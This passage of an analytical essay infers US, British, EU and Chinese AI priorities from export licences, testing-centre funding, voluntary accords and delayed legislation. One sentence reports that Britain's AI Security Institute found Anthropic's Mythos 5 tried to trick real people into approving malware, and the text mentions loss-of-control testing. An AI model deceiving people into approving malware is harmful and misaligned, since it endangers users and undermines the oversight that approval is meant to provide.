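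The number of chips Washington was willing to license is better evidence of American goals than the number that reached China. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But his department had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

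That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have booked the rest as sales, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure may have been wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China, but gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Exports stayed small mainly because Beijing restricted them, so the low volume is not evidence that Washington was cautious.

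The November rule, by contrast, tightened export controls. In 2025 Commerce had dropped the only clear limits on renting American chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The new rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to 19 November, requires data centres to have a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

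Real concern for security could explain the rule, as could the Democrats' midterm victory two weeks earlier, which made hostile hearings about chip exports likely. But Trump also told Fox News that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer ones had overtaken them. He seems to define dominance as staying a generation ahead while selling the previous one, and the people who wrote the rule apparently wanted a wider gap.

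### The American testing centre and the voluntary accord

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test models for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre's share of the last budget was $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money.

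| Item | Amount | Multiple of the centre's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The centre, as the president requested for 2027 | $28 million | 2.8 |
| The centre's British counterpart, per year | About $80 million | 8 |
| The government's 25% of one quarter's licensed chip sales to China, at most | $600 million | 60 |
| Requested cut to the federal cyber-defence agency | $707 million | 71 |
| Pledge for AI in government-backed science, July 2026 | $5 billion | 500 |

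The British figure follows from a comparison in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports the cut, and Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports the pledge.

The budget request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's total from $1,184 million to $854 million, leaving out projects that members of Congress had added. An administration that wanted no testing could easily have cut the centre too, so the increase is a real sign that testing is a priority.

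The priority behind the request is less clear. NIST's stated purpose for the money begins with speeding up innovation and securing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats comes next, along with analysing Chinese models. NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for the centre: adoption at home, adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them is the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. A budget request is also partly a statement, since Congress may not provide the money the president asks for. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to give the centre a permanent legal basis, so some members of Congress wanted to go further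 than the president had.

The administration's treatment of the centre matters more. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His successor left after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. Some people told AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money, while others feared that the president would soften its findings.

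Publishing test results wouldn't slow American developers much, so competition with China is a poor excuse for stopping. Officials might want to hide details that would help attackers, or the centre may be failing to finish its reports because it has no leader. Neither explanation suggests that the administration gave much weight to informing the public.

The same is true of the administration's rules for testing models before release. Trump ordered the voluntary scheme in June 2026, and officials finished it in August. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance*, the government would have up to 30 days to review a model before its wider release. The rules reportedly exempted open-weight models. The White House didn't publish the scheme, and Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* notes that critics ranged from opponents of regulation to safety advocates. CBS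 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still secret in September. Secrecy can be justified when it stops developers from training models to pass a test, but the companies had already seen these rules, so it only kept outsiders from checking whether anyone followed them.

The White House accord of 29 September followed the same pattern. No court can enforce the six companies' promises, and Head Topics' *CAISSI Stops Publishing Research Amid Leadership Vacuum and White House Oversight Shift*, a summary of AP's reporting, notes that the administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept them. Trump described the accord as self-policing, and the White House said its goal was continued American leadership.

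He could instead have backed a bill that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar drafted over the summer. It would have required developers to manage the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and let the government go to court to block a model. The bill stalled in committee because Anthropic opposed parts of it and Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, wanted other agencies to lead the testing.

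The simplest reading is that the president ranked speed above safeguards. In the months before the accord, his administration had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so he was trying to remove binding rules without a federal one to replace them. An accord can take effect in a day, so he might have chosen it as a stopgap because he was worried about that summer's break-ins and Congress was still arguing, but he would then be expected to press for the law afterward. He may have put speed first because he thought the dangers were exaggerated, in which case he and the safety advocates might want much the same outcome and disagree about the facts.

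### Britain's missing bill

In November 2023 Britain's Conservative government brought 28 countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. It also founded the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, included a softer version of the promise. Labour had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

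In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The name change required no sacrifice, so on its own it shows only which audience ministers hoped to please.

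The institute's continued work is more informative. It tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to trick real people into approving malware. The old institute would also have run these tests for loss of control. The current institute also has about eight times the budget of the American centre, in a much smaller economy.

The institute's budget of roughly £60 million a year is small beside what ministers spend on growth. In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a single supercomputer in Edinburgh, enough to fund the institute for about twelve years. This comparison is weak evidence of the government's priorities, since a supercomputer costs more than a team of researchers however much a government values each. The decision to postpone the bill is better evidence, because passing a law takes little public money and ministers gave up a legal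 power to make companies cooperate.

Officially, ministers were consulting on a broader bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it to stay in step with Trump's administration and because they worried that companies might leave if the rules were too strict. Both worries reflect real constraints. Britain has no British-owned frontier developer; Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The institute tests unreleased models with developers' permission, which they might have withdrawn in response to a hostile law.

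Those constraints had loosened by late 2026. Anthropic was asking for binding rules in Washington, so it could hardly have left Britain over similar ones. Parliaments work slowly, so a few months without a bill prove little. If ministers still haven't introduced one a year or so after the companies asked for regulation, fear of losing those companies will no longer explain the delay.

Labour promised an AI law in 2024 and had not passed one by 2026. Comparing those two dates is fairer than comparing the Bletchley summit with the renaming of the AI Safety Institute, which happened under different governments. Labour's failure to pass the law suggests that it wanted one less than it wanted investment and good relations with Washington, and that it was content to fund safety research without one.

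### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies were originally due to comply from August 2026, or August 2027 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a pause, a Commission spokesman said there would be none, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

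The Commission's reason was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies need in order to show they comply. This is a better excuse than most, because the standards were indeed late and companies can't reasonably prepare to meet them before they are written.

The design of the delay helps to test whether missing standards were the real reason for it. The Commission first proposed that the duties should start a set time after the standards were ready, with the later dates as a final limit. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. If missing standards had been the only concern, the first version would have been enough, because it tied the end of the delay to their arrival. Legislators could answer that companies need to know the date in advance. But fixed dates also gave European industry extra months that the official reason didn't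 require, which fits the rival explanation that leaders had become more worried about falling behind America and China. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules in trade talks at the time, so foreign pressure may have contributed.

The EU delayed only some of its AI rules. Those for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, on schedule. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the EU had given up on safety for the sake of growth, it would have postponed these powers too. But they apply mostly to American companies, so keeping them placed little burden on European industry.

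Little is yet public about how the Commission has used these powers, which were only about four months old by December 2026. Its case against Google over shopping searches took nearly seven years from opening to fine, so slow progress now would show nothing. Its choice of which company to investigate first may be more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that the Commission offered as a way to show compliance, but Meta refused. If the Commission never asks Meta how else it complies, it will seem to prefer holding these powers to using them.

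### China's refusal of Nvidia's chips

The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI and to avoid depending on foreign technology. Those goals conflict whenever the best chip on offer is American. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in its H20 chip, and officials urged companies not to buy it. When the US government offered the H200 instead, the Chinese government limited that too.

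CNA's sources say that several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, a third of the number waiting in Hong Kong. China could have admitted them all, and its companies plainly wanted them. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market in October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The higher price partly reflects the risk of buying through intermediaries, but buyers would be unlikely to pay it if Chinese chips did the same work.

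Beijing therefore gave up near-term computing power for self-reliance. The evidence for this is unusually good because the companies' orders show what they would have bought. But officials didn't ban the H200 outright, as they would have if self-reliance were all they cared about. They let some in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and kept inference for Chinese suppliers.

The sacrifice was probably smaller than 600,000 chips, for two reasons. James reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance must stay outside the mainland, where the company can still use the chips through foreign data centres. And the chips in Hong Kong remain there, so Beijing can still change its mind. Washington's November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to use chips in foreign data centres. If Beijing goes on refusing the Hong Kong stock once its companies can no longer easily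 rent chips abroad, it will be giving up more computing power for self-reliance than before.

It is also unclear whether Beijing wants self-reliance for its own sake or as a means to more computing power later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that imported chips would supply 100 units of computing power every year. Chinese chips would supply 60 in the first year and, if companies bought them, 25% more each year after that. Over five years the imports would give 500 units and the Chinese chips about 492. Those totals are so close that even a small chance of Washington cutting off supply would make Chinese chips the better choice. A government that cared only about computing power and planned five years ahead would therefore also refuse the H200. The fear of a cut-off was reasonable, since Washington had stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again three months later and tightened its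 rules again in November 2026.

Another possibility is that Beijing was bargaining, and hoped to be offered the better Blackwell chips if it showed that it could do without the H200. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. If Beijing refused those as well, the bargaining explanation would be less likely, since they are not what it would be holding out for.

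### How inference about states compares with inference about firms

When a government settles several issues in one bargain, its choices show its priorities less clearly than a company's do. A company that delays a model is weighing that model's risks and revenue, whereas an American official who approves an H200 export licence may be thinking about rare earths, soybeans or the next summit. Governments also often keep their reasons secret. Washington may have intelligence about Chinese chipmakers that would make its licences look sensible, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. A government's choice may also be nobody's first choice, as when the Treasury wrote a rule that Commerce had to issue.

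In other ways, the evidence on governments is better than the evidence on developers. Legislatures publish drafts, amendments and votes, so there is often a written record of the option a government rejected, such as the Commission's first version of the delay. NIST publishes how much funding its testing centre received and how much the president requested, while no frontier developer reveals how much computing power its safety team requested. Officials who lose an argument also tend to complain in public, and Bessent did so without risking his savings, unlike some OpenAI employees.

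Governments also have fewer excuses than developers. A developer can say that it would slow down if its rivals did, but the American government could slow every American developer at once by law. Its main competitor is China, whose developers are months behind. A government that doesn't require even a published test can't blame competition between companies it could regulate. The EU has similar power over any company that sells to Europeans. Britain has less power because developers could do without its market.

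Some states also change leaders more often than others. Xi has led China since 2012, so a change in its chip policy is more likely to reflect a changed calculation than a new leader's preferences. This makes China's choices easier to interpret, but the advantage is partly lost because Chinese ministries rarely explain their decisions and didn't answer Reuters' questions about the H200.

Observers can learn what a government values from bargains across issues when the terms become visible. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. If Trump drops the rule to keep the minerals coming, he will have shown that he values the supply more than the extra gap in computing power, at least for the length of the next truce. If he keeps the rule and the minerals stop, the Treasury's view of security will have prevailed, with losses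 that American manufacturers can measure.
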